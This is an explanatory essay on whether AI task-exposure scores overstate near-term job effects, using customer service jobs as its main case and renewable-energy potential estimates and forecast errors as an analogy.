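# AI exposure and realizable automation: do task-exposure studies overstate near-term effects on jobs?

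## What is the difference between what AI could do and what it will be used to do?

Task-exposure studies estimate how much of the work in each occupation artificial intelligence could do or speed up. Researchers rate each task in a job against the abilities of current AI systems, then average the ratings. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated occupations across the US economy for exposure to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting scores "a central empirical input" to the debate over the future of work, and readers often take such figures for forecasts of job loss. Energy analysts make a similar estimate, the technical potential of a source such as wind or sunlight, but they distinguish it from what would be profitable and from what anyone could build by a given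 year. The same distinctions apply to AI and work, though less exactly.

A customer service representative answers questions, takes orders, handles returns and complaints, and writes up each contact, usually by phone or on a screen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculated from the 2023 ratings that language models could in theory speed up 90 percent of the tasks in office and administrative work, the group of occupations that includes customer service. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used a different rating by the same researchers, of how much of a task AI could complete, and got 75.5 percent for the group. By either figure, most of the group's work is exposed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Customer Service Representatives* (2026), counted 2,666,000 customer service representative jobs in the United States in 2025,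 but neither exposure figure is a forecast of how many of these jobs there will be in three years.

Exposure figures cannot show what AI will be used to do. They do give a reason to look for change in customer service before roofing, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used them in roughly that way, to choose occupations for closer research before making its projections. It projects that customer service employment will fall 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. At an even pace, that is about 43,000 jobs in three years, less than 2 percent of the occupation. The projection could easily be wrong, but it does not conflict with the 90 percent figure, which is not a forecast of job losses.

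### Tasks, exposure and displacement

In exposure studies, a task is one unit of work within an occupation. The usual source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The edition that Eloundou and colleagues used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For customer service, two of the tasks on O*NET OnLine are conferring with customers to give information, take orders, cancel accounts or get the details of a complaint, and keeping records of those dealings. An occupation is the set of tasks that employers pay one kind of worker to perform. Its exposure is the share of those tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

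AI automates a task when it does the task in place of a person, as when a chatbot handles a refund from start to finish. If software drafts the reply and a representative corrects and sends it, that is augmentation, because AI is helping a person who still does the task. Eloundou and colleagues chose not to separate the two. They rated a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Both the chatbot and the drafting software could meet that test.

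Displacement is a fall in demand for workers in a job because of automation, and it can happen without dismissals. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives even as the occupation shrinks, all of them to replace people who leave. An employer can therefore shrink a call center by not filling vacancies. Augmentation can also reduce the number of workers if each representative handles more calls and the total number of calls stays the same.

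Exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome," as *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) puts it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. A call center might buy an AI system and leave everyone on the same calls, or it might move the routine calls to the system and assign the people to complaints. Nobody would lose their job in either case. Whether workers use AI at all depends on factors outside the task, which *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) identifies as their own perceptions, the employer's policies and the state of the labor market.

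Occupations can rank high on exposure but low on use. A review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives several clerical and office jobs as examples. Customer service ranks high on both, at least in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure counts a task that AI could speed up only if people's use of Claude for it at work passes a threshold. Customer service representatives rank second among all occupations, at 70.1 percent in the table that The Decoder reproduced. This does not mean that AI handles 70 percent of the calls, because a task that passes the threshold counts whether a few employers or nearly all of them have handed it over to AI.

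### The energy analysts' ladder

Energy analysts have separate names for the quantities that lie between a natural resource and a working power plant. The largest is theoretical potential, the whole physical supply, such as all the sunlight that reaches a territory in a year (Ball and Wietschel, *Assessment of the potentials for renewable energy sources*, 2009). Technical potential is what a technology could yield from that supply, given its performance and the limits of terrain, environment and land use (National Laboratory of the Rockies, the US government laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, *Energy Technical Potential*, 2026). Economic potential is the part of the technical potential that would cost less than the revenue it would bring, leaving out customer demand and most policy (National Laboratory of the Rockies, *Renewable Energy Economic Potential*,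 2025). For European renewables, *Long Term Potentials and Costs of RES* (Hoefnagels, Junginger and colleagues, 2011) defines realizable potential as the most that could be achieved by a stated year, given limits such as planning rules and how fast a market can grow.

The AI counterpart of theoretical potential would be all paid work, meaning every task in O*NET, whether or not a machine can do it. The analogy is weak because nothing determines what software may one day learn to do in the way that physics determines how much sunlight falls on Spain.

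Exposure matches technical potential much better. Both take the technology's performance as given and ignore what it costs and whether anyone wants it. Economic potential corresponds to the exposed work for which AI costs less than the labor it saves, including the employer's costs of installing it, checking its output and reorganizing around it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes recent research as shifting from whether automating a task is technically feasible toward whether it would be profitable. Realizable potential corresponds to realizable automation, which is the part of exposed work that AI could take over by a stated year, given costs, barriers and the speed of adoption.

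The laboratory calls technical potential an "upper-boundary estimate." If the estimate is 100 units and only 20 appear, that would discredit a forecast but not an upper bound, which only a result above 100 would contradict. According to the summary in *U.S. Renewable Energy Technical Potentials*, carried by the US solar trade association SEIA, the laboratory's 2012 estimates mostly left out economic and market constraints and so did not represent "a level of renewable generation that might actually be deployed." Eloundou and colleagues gave a similar warning about their scores. They did not predict when employers would adopt the technology, and they wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation. Lund and colleagues call the scores "signals, not forecasts" and complain that such warnings tend to drop away as other researchers reuse the scores.

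The ceiling also rises over time. Hoefnagels and colleagues observe that technical potential grows as research and experience improve the equipment. Exposure similarly grows as AI models improve, and they have improved a great deal since early 2023. An old exposure score can therefore be too low as a ceiling but still far too high as a forecast for next year. Realizable potential is closest to a forecast, but it is also a maximum, because Hoefnagels and colleagues define it by assuming that every existing barrier can be overcome and every driving force is at work.

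An exposure score measures a share of work at one moment, not the change in jobs between one year and another. A score of 90 percent is compatible with no change in employment by 2029 and a collapse by 2040, or with a small early decline that then stops. Hoefnagels and colleagues therefore insist that a realizable potential has to refer to a certain year.

A dated forecast can also be checked against later data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once projected that customer service employment would slip from 2,923,400 jobs in 2020 to 2,888,800 in 2030, but by 2025 the count was already more than 220,000 below the 2030 figure. The 2025 count is also below the endpoint of a later projection, reported by the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline in *The Future*, of a fall from 2.98 million in 2022 to 2.82 million in 2032. Counts from different editions may not be strictly comparable, and they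 do not show what caused the decline. The Bureau's explanation has long included self-service websites and phone menus, which do not depend on language models. Still, both projections seem to have underestimated the decline, so a forecast is not necessarily reliable just because it is much smaller than an exposure score.

### From exposed work to labor saved

Getting from an exposure score to an effect on labor takes several more quantities. Arnon, adapting a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies the share of economic activity that is exposed by the share of exposed tasks worth automating, by the saving where firms adopt AI, and by an adoption rate that rises over time. Arnon's aim is to project productivity, so the calculation also includes labor's share of income from the exposed tasks. For the labor saved in an occupation a shorter version will do:

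L(t) = E × w × a(t) × s

Here E is the exposed share of the occupation's work, measured in hours, and w is the share of that exposed work worth handing to AI, wholly or in part. a(t) is the share of the work worth handing over for which employers have AI in use by date t, and s is the average fraction of labor saved on a task where AI is in use. The product of these four terms, L(t), is the fraction of the occupation's labor saved by date t.

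Arnon defines the adoption term relative to the tasks that AI can profitably automate. A survey in which 40 percent of firms report using AI does not measure this, because a firm that uses AI for only one task in ten still counts as a user. Better models raise E and s, and falling costs raise w, so a calculation for 2029 needs 2029 values for every term.

For customer service, let E be 0.9. Suppose, for illustration, that half the exposed work is worth handing to AI and that within three years employers use AI for half of that. AI is then involved in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 percent, of the hours. If AI replaces the person completely on those tasks, s is 1 and AI saves 22.5 percent of the labor, equivalent to about 600,000 of the 2025 jobs.

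If AI only assists, the saving is much smaller. Arnon lists a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which a generative AI assistant raised the rate at which customer service agents completed tasks by 14 percent. That is about 12 percent less labor per task (1 − 1/1.14), well short of the halving assumed in the exposure rating, though the assistant was an early one and current systems can do much more. With s at 0.12, the labor saved is roughly 2.8 percent, equivalent to about 74,000 jobs. The earlier result is eight times as large, although both use the same exposure score.

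Labor saved is also not yet jobs lost. If the amount of service that customers want changes by a fraction g, and hours per worker stay the same, employment ends up at

(1 − L) × (1 + g)

times its starting level. With 22.5 percent of labor saved, demand would have to grow by 29 percent to keep everyone employed; with 2.8 percent saved, growth of just under 3 percent would do it. Cheaper service could raise demand, if companies answer the phone for longer hours or customers bother to ask about things they used to let go. The Bureau also expects some companies to keep in-house service centers as a way to stand out from competitors, particularly for complicated inquiries. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* makes the related point that when AI takes over the most exposed parts of a job and people concentrate on the rest, productivity can rise without a proportional loss of jobs. But g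 can be negative too, for reasons unconnected with AI, and then employment falls further than the labor saving alone would imply.

Since w, a(t) and s cannot exceed one, L(t) cannot exceed E. Treating an up-to-date exposure score as the share of labor that AI will save by some date therefore overstates the saving, unless all the exposed work is worth automating, every employer has automated it by then, and no human effort remains. The size of the gap between E and L(t) in three years, and how fast it closes, must be estimated from evidence.

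Renewable energy offers a precedent for judging whether exposure scores mislead people about jobs. Analysts have published estimates of its technical potential for decades, and these can be compared with the wind and solar plants built since. If people mistook the estimates for forecasts and construction then fell short, there is a case for discounting exposure scores heavily. The case is weaker if the estimates held up as ceilings and the supposedly realistic forecasts for specific years were wrong.

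## How do energy analysts get from a resource to what can be built?

An estimate of potential in megawatt-hours is hard to interpret without knowing what the analysts counted. To estimate the technical potential of wind, they map the wind and exclude land where nobody could build. They multiply the remaining area by the power density, the generating capacity that fits on each square kilometer. They then multiply by the capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that the equipment would produce over a year.

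The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, makes such estimates routinely. *U.S. State Wind Resource Potential* (Wood, 2014) describes one set, which started from a wind map with 200-meter resolution. The laboratory kept the land where a turbine 80 meters above the ground would reach a capacity factor of at least 30 percent before losses. It then removed places where development was unlikely, such as wilderness, parks, cities and water. The 30 percent cutoff is partly economic, since a turbine also turns in weaker wind but earns less. Some economics can therefore enter even an estimate that is supposed to ignore cost.

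### One square kilometer of wind

Take a square kilometer that is still available after the exclusions and has just enough wind to meet the 30 percent cutoff. In a global assessment, NREL assumed 5 megawatts of turbines per square kilometer, in working order 95 percent of the time. It also assumed an array efficiency of 90 percent, meaning that the turbines lose a tenth of their output because they stand in one another's wake. A year has 8,760 hours, so the square kilometer yields

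5 MW × 8,760 h × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 11,200 MWh a year

The same turbines would produce 43,800 megawatt-hours if they ran at full power around the clock. Analysts complete the technical estimate by repeating this calculation for every piece of eligible land and adding up the results.

The power density is uncertain. *Solar Photovoltaics and Land-Based Wind Technical Potential and Supply Curves* (Lopez, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 edition of the laboratory's estimates, uses 6-megawatt turbines, so 5 megawatts per square kilometer can only be an average over a large wind farm. Its model now places individual turbines according to the wind, cost, wake losses and restrictions at each site, and the density follows from that layout instead of being fixed in advance. The median density was 7 megawatts per square kilometer counting only the land where turbines may stand, and 3 counting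 all the land inside the wind farm's outline. With the other assumptions unchanged, the example would yield about 15,700 megawatt-hours at the higher density and 6,700 at the lower.

In 2012 the laboratory applied this procedure to six technologies, state by state. According to the abstract of *U.S. Renewable Energy Technical Potentials*, the laboratory's analysts took the power density, capacity factor and land-use limits for each technology from their own research, published work and professional contacts. They reported square kilometers of available land, megawatts of capacity and gigawatt-hours of electricity. In its summary on the U.S. Department of Energy's website, the laboratory did not present these amounts as a level that might actually be deployed. The arithmetic behind the 11,200 megawatt-hours shows why, since it leaves out the price of electricity, the cost of a turbine and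 local demand for power.

Some planners discount the technical potential before they consider costs. According to *Economic Potential Assessments*, the planners of renewable energy zones in the western United States assumed that developers could use only 25 percent of the land with a wind resource and 3.5 percent of the land with a solar resource. These figures were judgments, made with advice from experts and interested parties, to account for constraints that the planners could not identify or predict.

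### Which sites would pay

Economic potential depends on a comparison between two amounts of money at each site. The levelized cost is what a plant must earn per megawatt-hour, over its whole life, to cover building and running it. In a simple form it is

levelized cost = (capital cost × fixed charge rate + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

where the fixed charge rate is the fraction of the capital cost that the plant has to recover each year. For wind, Lopez and colleagues assumed a capital cost of $1,150 per kilowatt in a 200-megawatt wind farm, running costs of $27 per kilowatt a year and a fixed charge rate of about 8 percent, with costs projected for 2030. Each kilowatt then has to earn about $119 a year, and the 5 megawatts on the example square kilometer about $597,000. Divided by 11,200 megawatt-hours, that is $53 per megawatt-hour, before the cost of a line to the grid. A windier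 square kilometer, with a capacity factor of 40 percent before losses, would produce about 15,000 megawatt-hours from the same equipment, at $40 each.

The other amount, the levelized avoided cost, is the revenue available to the plant. Analysts estimate it from the value of the electricity and generating capacity that the plant would displace elsewhere on the system. If the avoided cost at both places were $45 per megawatt-hour, only the plant at the windier one would cover its cost. Together, the two places would have a technical potential of about 26,200 megawatt-hours and an economic potential of 15,000.

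Brown, Beiter and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Renewable Energy Economic Potential in the United States*, made this comparison at more than 150,000 sites. They subtracted the levelized cost from the avoided cost and added up the technical potential of every site where the difference was positive. They covered land-based wind, large solar plants, rooftop and other distributed solar, hydropower, geothermal energy and biomass. The technical potential of all these together was 322,187 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours), against about 4,100 that the United States generated from all sources in 2013. The economic potential depended heavily on what they counted as value:

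| Value counted at each site | With capacity value (TWh a year) | Without capacity value (TWh a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Market value of the electricity | 7,140 | 3,184 |
| Market value plus avoided external costs, mainly carbon emissions | 41,909 | 12,785 |
| The same, but falling as wind and solar supply more of the total | 1,991 | 1,460 |

Capacity value is credit for reducing the need for other power plants. All six figures use the same projected 2020 costs for renewable technology, yet they range from about a third of US generation to more than ten times as much.

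The potential drops between the second and third rows because the sites in the second row were tested one at a time. A solar plant may be profitable if it is the only new one, but solar plants in a region all produce most around midday. Each addition makes midday electricity less valuable, so thousands of sites that would each be profitable alone may not be profitable if all are built. When Brown and colleagues allowed for this, the economic potential of large solar plants, with capacity value, fell from 33,523 terawatt-hours to 606. The adjustment was rough. They applied modeled results for California broadly, and they warned that the wind figures might still be too high because the method stopped reducing wind's value once its share of generation passed 40 percent. The third row is probably the most realistic of the three, but its exact numbers deserve little confidence.

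Economic potential also changes quickly with costs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New Report* (2015) gave results from the same study at the costs of different years, including the social cost of carbon. The potential beyond existing plants was 250 terawatt-hours at 2010 costs and 820 at 2014 costs, more than triple, although the wind and solar resources had not changed. At the costs then projected for 2030, it exceeded 75 percent of US annual demand.

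NREL's abstract of the study mentions another way to define the economic test, which is to compare the cost of renewable electricity with that of a benchmark, such as a new gas plant. Under either definition, the result is a screening tool. Brown and colleagues did not try to project deployment, and they left out trade in electricity between sites. Their framework is static, so it cannot represent how many of the profitable sites developers could reach in five years.

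### What can be built by a given year

A profitable site still needs planning permission, equipment and people to install it. In their work on Europe, Hoefnagels and colleagues estimate realizable potential, which takes these limits into account and applies to a given date. They started with the database of Green-X, a computer model of renewable energy in the European Union. The database contains potentials and costs for each technology in each country.

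A limit on market growth reduces how much can be built by a given date. As an invented example, suppose that a country has profitable sites for 100 gigawatts of wind, that its industry installed 2 gigawatts last year, and that yearly installations can grow by at most 20 percent a year. In five years the industry can add about 18 gigawatts. If slow permitting holds growth to 5 percent, it can add fewer than 12. In either case, more than 80 gigawatts would still be profitable but could not be built in that time.

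Green-X treats obstacles such as these permits as non-economic barriers. For each technology and country, the model has a realizable potential for each year as well as for 2020 or 2030, and the yearly amount depends on how severe the barriers are. The 2030 total is what the fastest possible path would reach. Barriers reduce deployment below that level, even with the same resource and subsidies.

Hoefnagels and colleagues estimated the realizable potential for electricity, heat and transport fuels in the 27 countries then in the European Union at 554 million tonnes of oil equivalent up to 2030, 59 percent more than their estimate for 2020. The potential for solar panels more than tripled between the two dates, while that for large hydropower and solid biomass hardly changed. Young industries gain most from ten more years because more of their resource is still unused and their growth, though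 limited each year, has longer to compound.

The same 554 million tonnes would have met 45 percent of the European Union's energy demand in 2005, but 37.5 percent in 2030 if consumption grew as expected under existing policies. With strong efficiency measures, the 2030 share would be almost 48 percent. A potential stated as a percentage of demand can therefore rise or fall as demand changes, even if the amount that can be built stays the same.

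Analysts account for costs with a cost-resource curve, which *Modelling the future development of renewable energy technologies* (Held, 2010) describes as a combination of regional resource availability and generation cost. They rank the available sites from cheapest to most expensive and plot the cost of the next megawatt-hour against the total so far. The two square kilometers above would make a short curve with one step at $40 and another at $53. The part of the curve below a given price shows how much electricity could be generated profitably at that price.

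The curves in Green-X are dynamic, so their costs and quantities can change from one simulated year to the next. As developers use up good sites, the remaining curve starts at more expensive ones. Experience with building makes the equipment cheaper, which lowers the whole curve. The amount available each year can also grow as the industry expands. The model calculates these changes from the previous year's outcomes and the policy in force. A subsidy in one year can therefore lower costs in later years, so developers build more even if the subsidy stays the same.

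Realizable potential in this sense can be as large as economic potential, or larger, because it accounts for limits on growth and planning but includes expensive plants that would need government support. It is the better measure of what a subsidy could achieve, but is likely to overestimate what will be built without one. Held, whose work supplied most of the wind and solar estimates that Hoefnagels and colleagues used, built a separate model of how individual investors respond to such cost curves. In its scenarios, renewable electricity in Europe reached between 1,400 and 2,000 terawatt-hours by 2050, depending on the ambition of the policies and the type of support.

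### Where local opposition enters the estimate

McKenna, Pfenninger and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing methods and assumptions for high-resolution large-scale onshore wind energy potential assessments*, use slightly different terms. They define the land available for turbines as a separate geographical potential, which other analysts often include in the technical potential. They also add a feasible potential, the part of the economic potential that remains after non-technical and non-economic constraints such as public opposition, market barriers and inertia. This resembles realizable potential, but its definition includes no date or yearly growth limit.

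McKenna and colleagues call their own classification an oversimplification and say that the border between geographical and feasible potential is vague. For example, analysts usually apply setbacks, the rules that keep turbines away from homes, at the start, when they exclude land, as if they were physical features of the land. But setback distances are usually much larger than noise and visual limits require, and a legislature can change them. An analyst could just as well treat them as a social constraint and apply them at the end.

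The amount of land available depends heavily on the setback distance. A 600-meter setback around a single isolated house rules out about 1.1 square kilometers, and a 1,000-meter setback rules out about 3.1, because the area grows with the square of the distance. In Germany, where there are homes almost everywhere, the technical potential with a 1,000-meter setback is only a third of what it is with a 600-meter one, according to research that McKenna and colleagues cite. The definition of a settlement also matters. Applying a 1,000-meter setback to mixed-use areas as well as purely residential ones cuts the available German land by more than 30 percent.

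Studies differ widely in where they assume turbines can be built. In those that McKenna and colleagues reviewed, the minimum distance from settlements ranged from zero to 3 kilometers. Some studies excluded all forests, while others allowed turbines in part of them. Studies that cover several countries seldom use local rules and often apply the same distance everywhere. Two estimates of a country's technical potential can therefore differ by a large factor even when neither contains a calculation error.

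Analysts estimating US wind potential used to pay little attention to local rules. Lopez, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Land use and turbine technology influences on wind potential*, explain that rough estimates were good enough as long as the potential seemed far larger than anything the industry would build. By 2021 energy modelers were studying scenarios in which wind supplied 40 percent or more of US electricity, and the limits on land began to matter. The researchers collected 271 county ordinances and 7 sets of state rules on turbine height and setbacks. Their estimates of wind potential in the 48 contiguous states ranged from 2.3 to 15.1 terawatts of capacity, depending on how strictly they restricted siting.

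They also found that more advanced turbines reduced the potential capacity by 20 percent. Many ordinances tie the setback to the height of the turbine, so taller turbines have to stand farther from houses and roads. But each unit of capacity produced more electricity, so total generation changed by only about 1 percent.

The 2023 edition by Lopez and colleagues carries this approach further, with three scenarios. Open Access excludes only physical obstacles and legally protected land. Reference Access adds existing ordinances and current industry practice, including local bans on wind farms, and Limited Access adds stricter environmental, military and setback restrictions. Where a county already has an ordinance, the researchers apply it as written in the second and third scenarios. Elsewhere they assume that similar rules will spread. Reference Access uses the median of the existing rules,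 which means 400 meters between a turbine and a building, and Limited Access uses the 90th percentile, which means 1,000 meters. For wind, the results are:

| Scenario | Developable land (thousand km²) | Capacity (GW) | Generation (TWh a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open Access | 5,962 | 15,040 | 50,203 |
| Reference Access | 1,923 | 11,120 | 38,037 |
| Limited Access | 800 | 5,944 | 20,136 |

Moving from Open to Reference Access reduces the land by 68 percent but the capacity by only 26 percent. At a fixed density of 5 megawatts per square kilometer, both would have fallen by the same percentage. The difference is probably because turbines have to stand well apart anyway, so the gaps between them can include places where no turbine could go, such as a road or a farmhouse garden. Older estimates that multiplied land by a fixed density may therefore have overstated how much setbacks reduce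 capacity.

Applying rules to counties that have not passed them adds a guess about local politics to an estimate of technical potential. This makes the estimate more useful to a planner but blurs the distinction between what the technology could yield and what people will permit. The three scenarios at least keep the guess visible. Lopez and colleagues (2021) did not estimate how likely each scenario was, and they said the scenarios did not describe likely future conditions.

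The estimates also change between editions for purely technical reasons. In the 2024 edition of *Renewable Energy Technical Potential and Supply Curves for the Contiguous United States*, Lopez, Zuckerman and colleagues (2025) estimated potential wind generation under Reference Access at 30,575 terawatt-hours, a fifth less than a year earlier. They had updated the siting data and turbine costs, accounted for shutdowns in ice and extreme cold, and improved the calculation of wake losses, which the old method had underestimated by about 40 percent at the one site where they could make a close comparison. The Limited Access estimate fell to 14,267 terawatt-hours, still more than three times what all US power plants generated in 2013.

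## Did technical-potential estimates overstate how much renewable energy was built

NREL estimated in 2012 that large solar plants on rural land in the United States had a technical potential of about 280,600 terawatt-hours a year, according to pv magazine's *US* (2012). US customers bought about 3,750 terawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2010. In 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, US solar panels of all types produced about 300 terawatt-hours, roughly 0.1% of the 2012 estimate, and wind turbines produced about 450.

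The estimate shows that the United States has enough sun and land to run on solar power many times over. It would have been very inaccurate as a forecast and gives almost no information about how much solar power the country will build, because land does not limit construction. Developers stop building when they run out of buyers, and customers would have had to buy 75 times as much electricity as they did in 2010 to use that much solar power.

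Rooftop solar is a fairer test because the country could have used all the electricity it might supply. NREL estimated its potential at 818 terawatt-hours a year, a little over a fifth of 2010 electricity sales. In 2024, small solar systems, most of them on roofs, generated about a tenth of that. Generation stayed below the estimated limit, but as a forecast for the next decade the estimate would have been about ten times too high.

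### How a ceiling turns into a headline

People do mistake estimates of technical potential for forecasts, and the wording of an estimate can encourage this. NREL's draft *Near-Term Practical and Ultimate Technical Potential for Renewable Resources* (2006) put the "near-term practical" potential of renewables at 99 to 124 percent of the electricity the United States was expected to generate in 2020. The draft did apply some practical limits. It assumed that solar panels had no storage and so could not meet demand at night, and it counted only geothermal fields that had already been discovered. It capped wind at 20 percent of generation to keep the grid stable, a figure based on a published range of 4 to 50 percent. But it left out costs and markets, and it described its figures as rough estimates rather than feasible projections.

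The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a US group that campaigns against nuclear power, summarized the draft in its *Factoid #18*, headlined "Renewable Resources Could Provide 99 Percent of U.S. Electricity Generation by 2020." The text repeated NREL's warning, but someone who read only the headline would have taken it as a prediction for 2020. Renewables supplied about a fifth of US electricity that year.

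The draft also relied on a real forecast, the government's projection that the country would generate 5,085 terawatt-hours in 2020. Actual generation was about 4,000, so this demand forecast was more than a quarter too high, although the technical-potential estimate that rested on it still held as an upper limit.

### Forecasts of solar power

The worst known forecasting errors in renewable energy were underestimates. The world added 50 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes long-range scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, and the editions from 2002 to 2010 had projected additions of between 1 and 5 gigawatts for that year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's journalism site, Unearthed.

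Later outlooks started from a higher level but had the same error. In the 2018 edition's main scenario, yearly additions fell steadily to 90 gigawatts in 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). In the 2022 edition, even a scenario designed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 had additions peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, compared that peak with the 593 gigawatts the world added in 2024.

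| IEA outlook | Solar additions it showed (GW a year) | Actual additions (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Editions of 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 in 2015 | 50 in 2015 |
| 2018, main scenario | Declining to 90 in 2035 | 593 in 2024 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Peak of 657 in 2040 | 593 in 2024 |

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the errors arose. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but kept projecting that installations would stay at about that level.

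According to Unearthed, the IEA replied that its main scenarios are not forecasts and only show where existing policies lead. This is partly fair, because governments often adopted new support for solar after an outlook came out. But existing policies were already producing growth, so they do not explain why the scenarios showed a flat line. The reply also does not cover the agency's market forecasts, which are meant to be predictions. In May 2020 the IEA expected the pandemic to hit renewable construction hard. A year later its forecast for 2021 was nearly 40 percent higher, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021).

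The LUT researchers examined IEA outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. The projections for solar and wind, which were growing fast from a small base, were less accurate. The researchers are not neutral. They favor an energy system run entirely on renewables, and their own work projects that the world will reach 63.4 terawatts of solar capacity, four times the highest figure in any IEA outlook they studied. But their historical comparison does not depend on that projection.

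The IEA's latest forecasts again show annual solar additions staying nearly flat. In October 2025 it lowered its forecast for renewables by 5 percent, mainly because of solar, and expected about 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2025 and 2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). Its newest forecast is 3.6 terawatts between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). Counting both end years, that is 600 gigawatts a year, hardly more than the world added in 2024. A new book is devoted to the agency's habit of underestimating solar (Hannam, *Chart of the Day*, 2026).

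The forecast of flat annual additions may be right this time. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* describes a fall in renewable construction in 2026, followed by a recovery. But the LUT researchers expect solar additions to reach a terawatt a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps three terawatts a year during the 2030s. A forecaster who has been too low for twenty years will eventually be too high if growth stops, but we can't tell from past errors when that will happen.

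### Europe's supposed maximum

Realizable potential is meant to be a maximum, so it should have been harder to exceed than an ordinary forecast. Hoefnagels and colleagues calculated that European renewable plants could generate 2,213 more terawatt-hours a year in 2030 than the plants that existed in 2005. Solar panels accounted for 17 percent of the increase in the fifteen older member states of the European Union and 25 percent in the twelve newer ones. Solar's share of the total increase must therefore be between about 376 and 553 terawatt-hours a year, probably in the lower part of that range because the countries with the largest potentials, such as France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, are all older members.

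The estimated solar potential more than tripled between 2020 and 2030, so the 2020 figure was at most about 185 terawatt-hours and probably below 150. Solar panels in the same countries generated between 150 and 160 terawatt-hours in 2020, so Europe probably exceeded the estimated maximum slightly. In 2024, the research group Ember counted 304 terawatt-hours of solar generation in the European Union, and British panels generated about 15 more. That total was approaching the low end of the range for 2030, and with growth of 10 percent a year it would have passed the low end in 2026.

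Onshore wind did even better. Hoefnagels and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the fifteen older EU members could realize 268 terawatt-hours (964 petajoules) a year by 2020. Onshore wind farms in those countries generated well over 300 terawatt-hours that year, so the estimate of realizable potential was too low. The technical potentials that Hoefnagels and colleagues list for western Europe ranged from 1,300 to 4,800 terawatt-hours, and generation has stayed below even the lowest of these.

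The same database's estimates for other technologies were far too high. In the older member states, tidal and wave power made up 13 percent of the additional potential for 2030, not much less than solar panels. Solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to collect heat, made up another 11 percent. Europe has built very little of either kind of plant since. Its one large tidal power station, at La Rance in France, opened in 1966. Scaling every realizable potential by the same factor would have improved some of the estimates and made others worse.

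### Hydrogen plants, grid queues and insulated homes

Green hydrogen is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolyzers. It could replace fossil fuels in uses that are hard to electrify, such as steelmaking and shipping. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects that developers had scheduled to open in 2023. The total fell as the date approached:

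| As of | Capacity due to open in 2023 (GW) |
|---|---:|
| 2021 | 4.3 |
| 2022 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 1.0 |
| Actually operating | 0.3 |

The last figure is 7 percent of the first, and even that overstates how much of the original plans was completed on time. Virtually none of the projects announced by 2021 opened on schedule; 86 percent of their capacity was late and 14 percent disappeared from the database. Most of the capacity that did open must therefore have come from projects added to the list later. Even among projects that had begun construction or reached a final investment decision by 2022, only 8 percent of the capacity opened on schedule. A final investment decision is the point at which the owners commit their money.

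Odenweller and Ueckerdt allow that the pandemic, high European electricity prices and rising interest rates made 2022 and 2023 unusually bad years. But the plans for 2030 have kept shrinking since. In 2024, the IEA counted projects that could produce up to 49 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen a year by 2030. This category also includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture. Its 2025 review, summarized in IEA's *Low-emissions hydrogen projects are set to grow strongly despite wave of cancellations*, lowered the figure to 37 million. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) lowered it to 27 million and classed only a little over 6 million as committed or very likely. Actual production in 2025 was almost 1 million tonnes.

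Yet the world's electrolyzer capacity doubled in 2025, to more than 4 gigawatts. The hydrogen industry can grow faster than most and still fall far short of announced plans, because those plans were based on even faster growth.

Developers of ordinary power plants also abandon most of what they propose. In the United States, a developer must request a connection to the transmission grid, then wait in a queue while engineers study what new equipment the grid would need. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) tracks requests filed between 2000 and 2018. By the end of 2023, developers had completed 19 percent of these projects, representing 14 percent of the capacity requested. A typical project completed in 2023 had taken about five years from request to operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

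A queue of connection requests is an even worse forecast than a list of hydrogen announcements. Filing a request used to be cheap, and developers often filed several to find the cheapest place to connect, planning to drop the rest. Some of the missing 86 percent of capacity was therefore never seriously planned. The lengthening wait is better evidence of a real obstacle because it affects the projects that do succeed.

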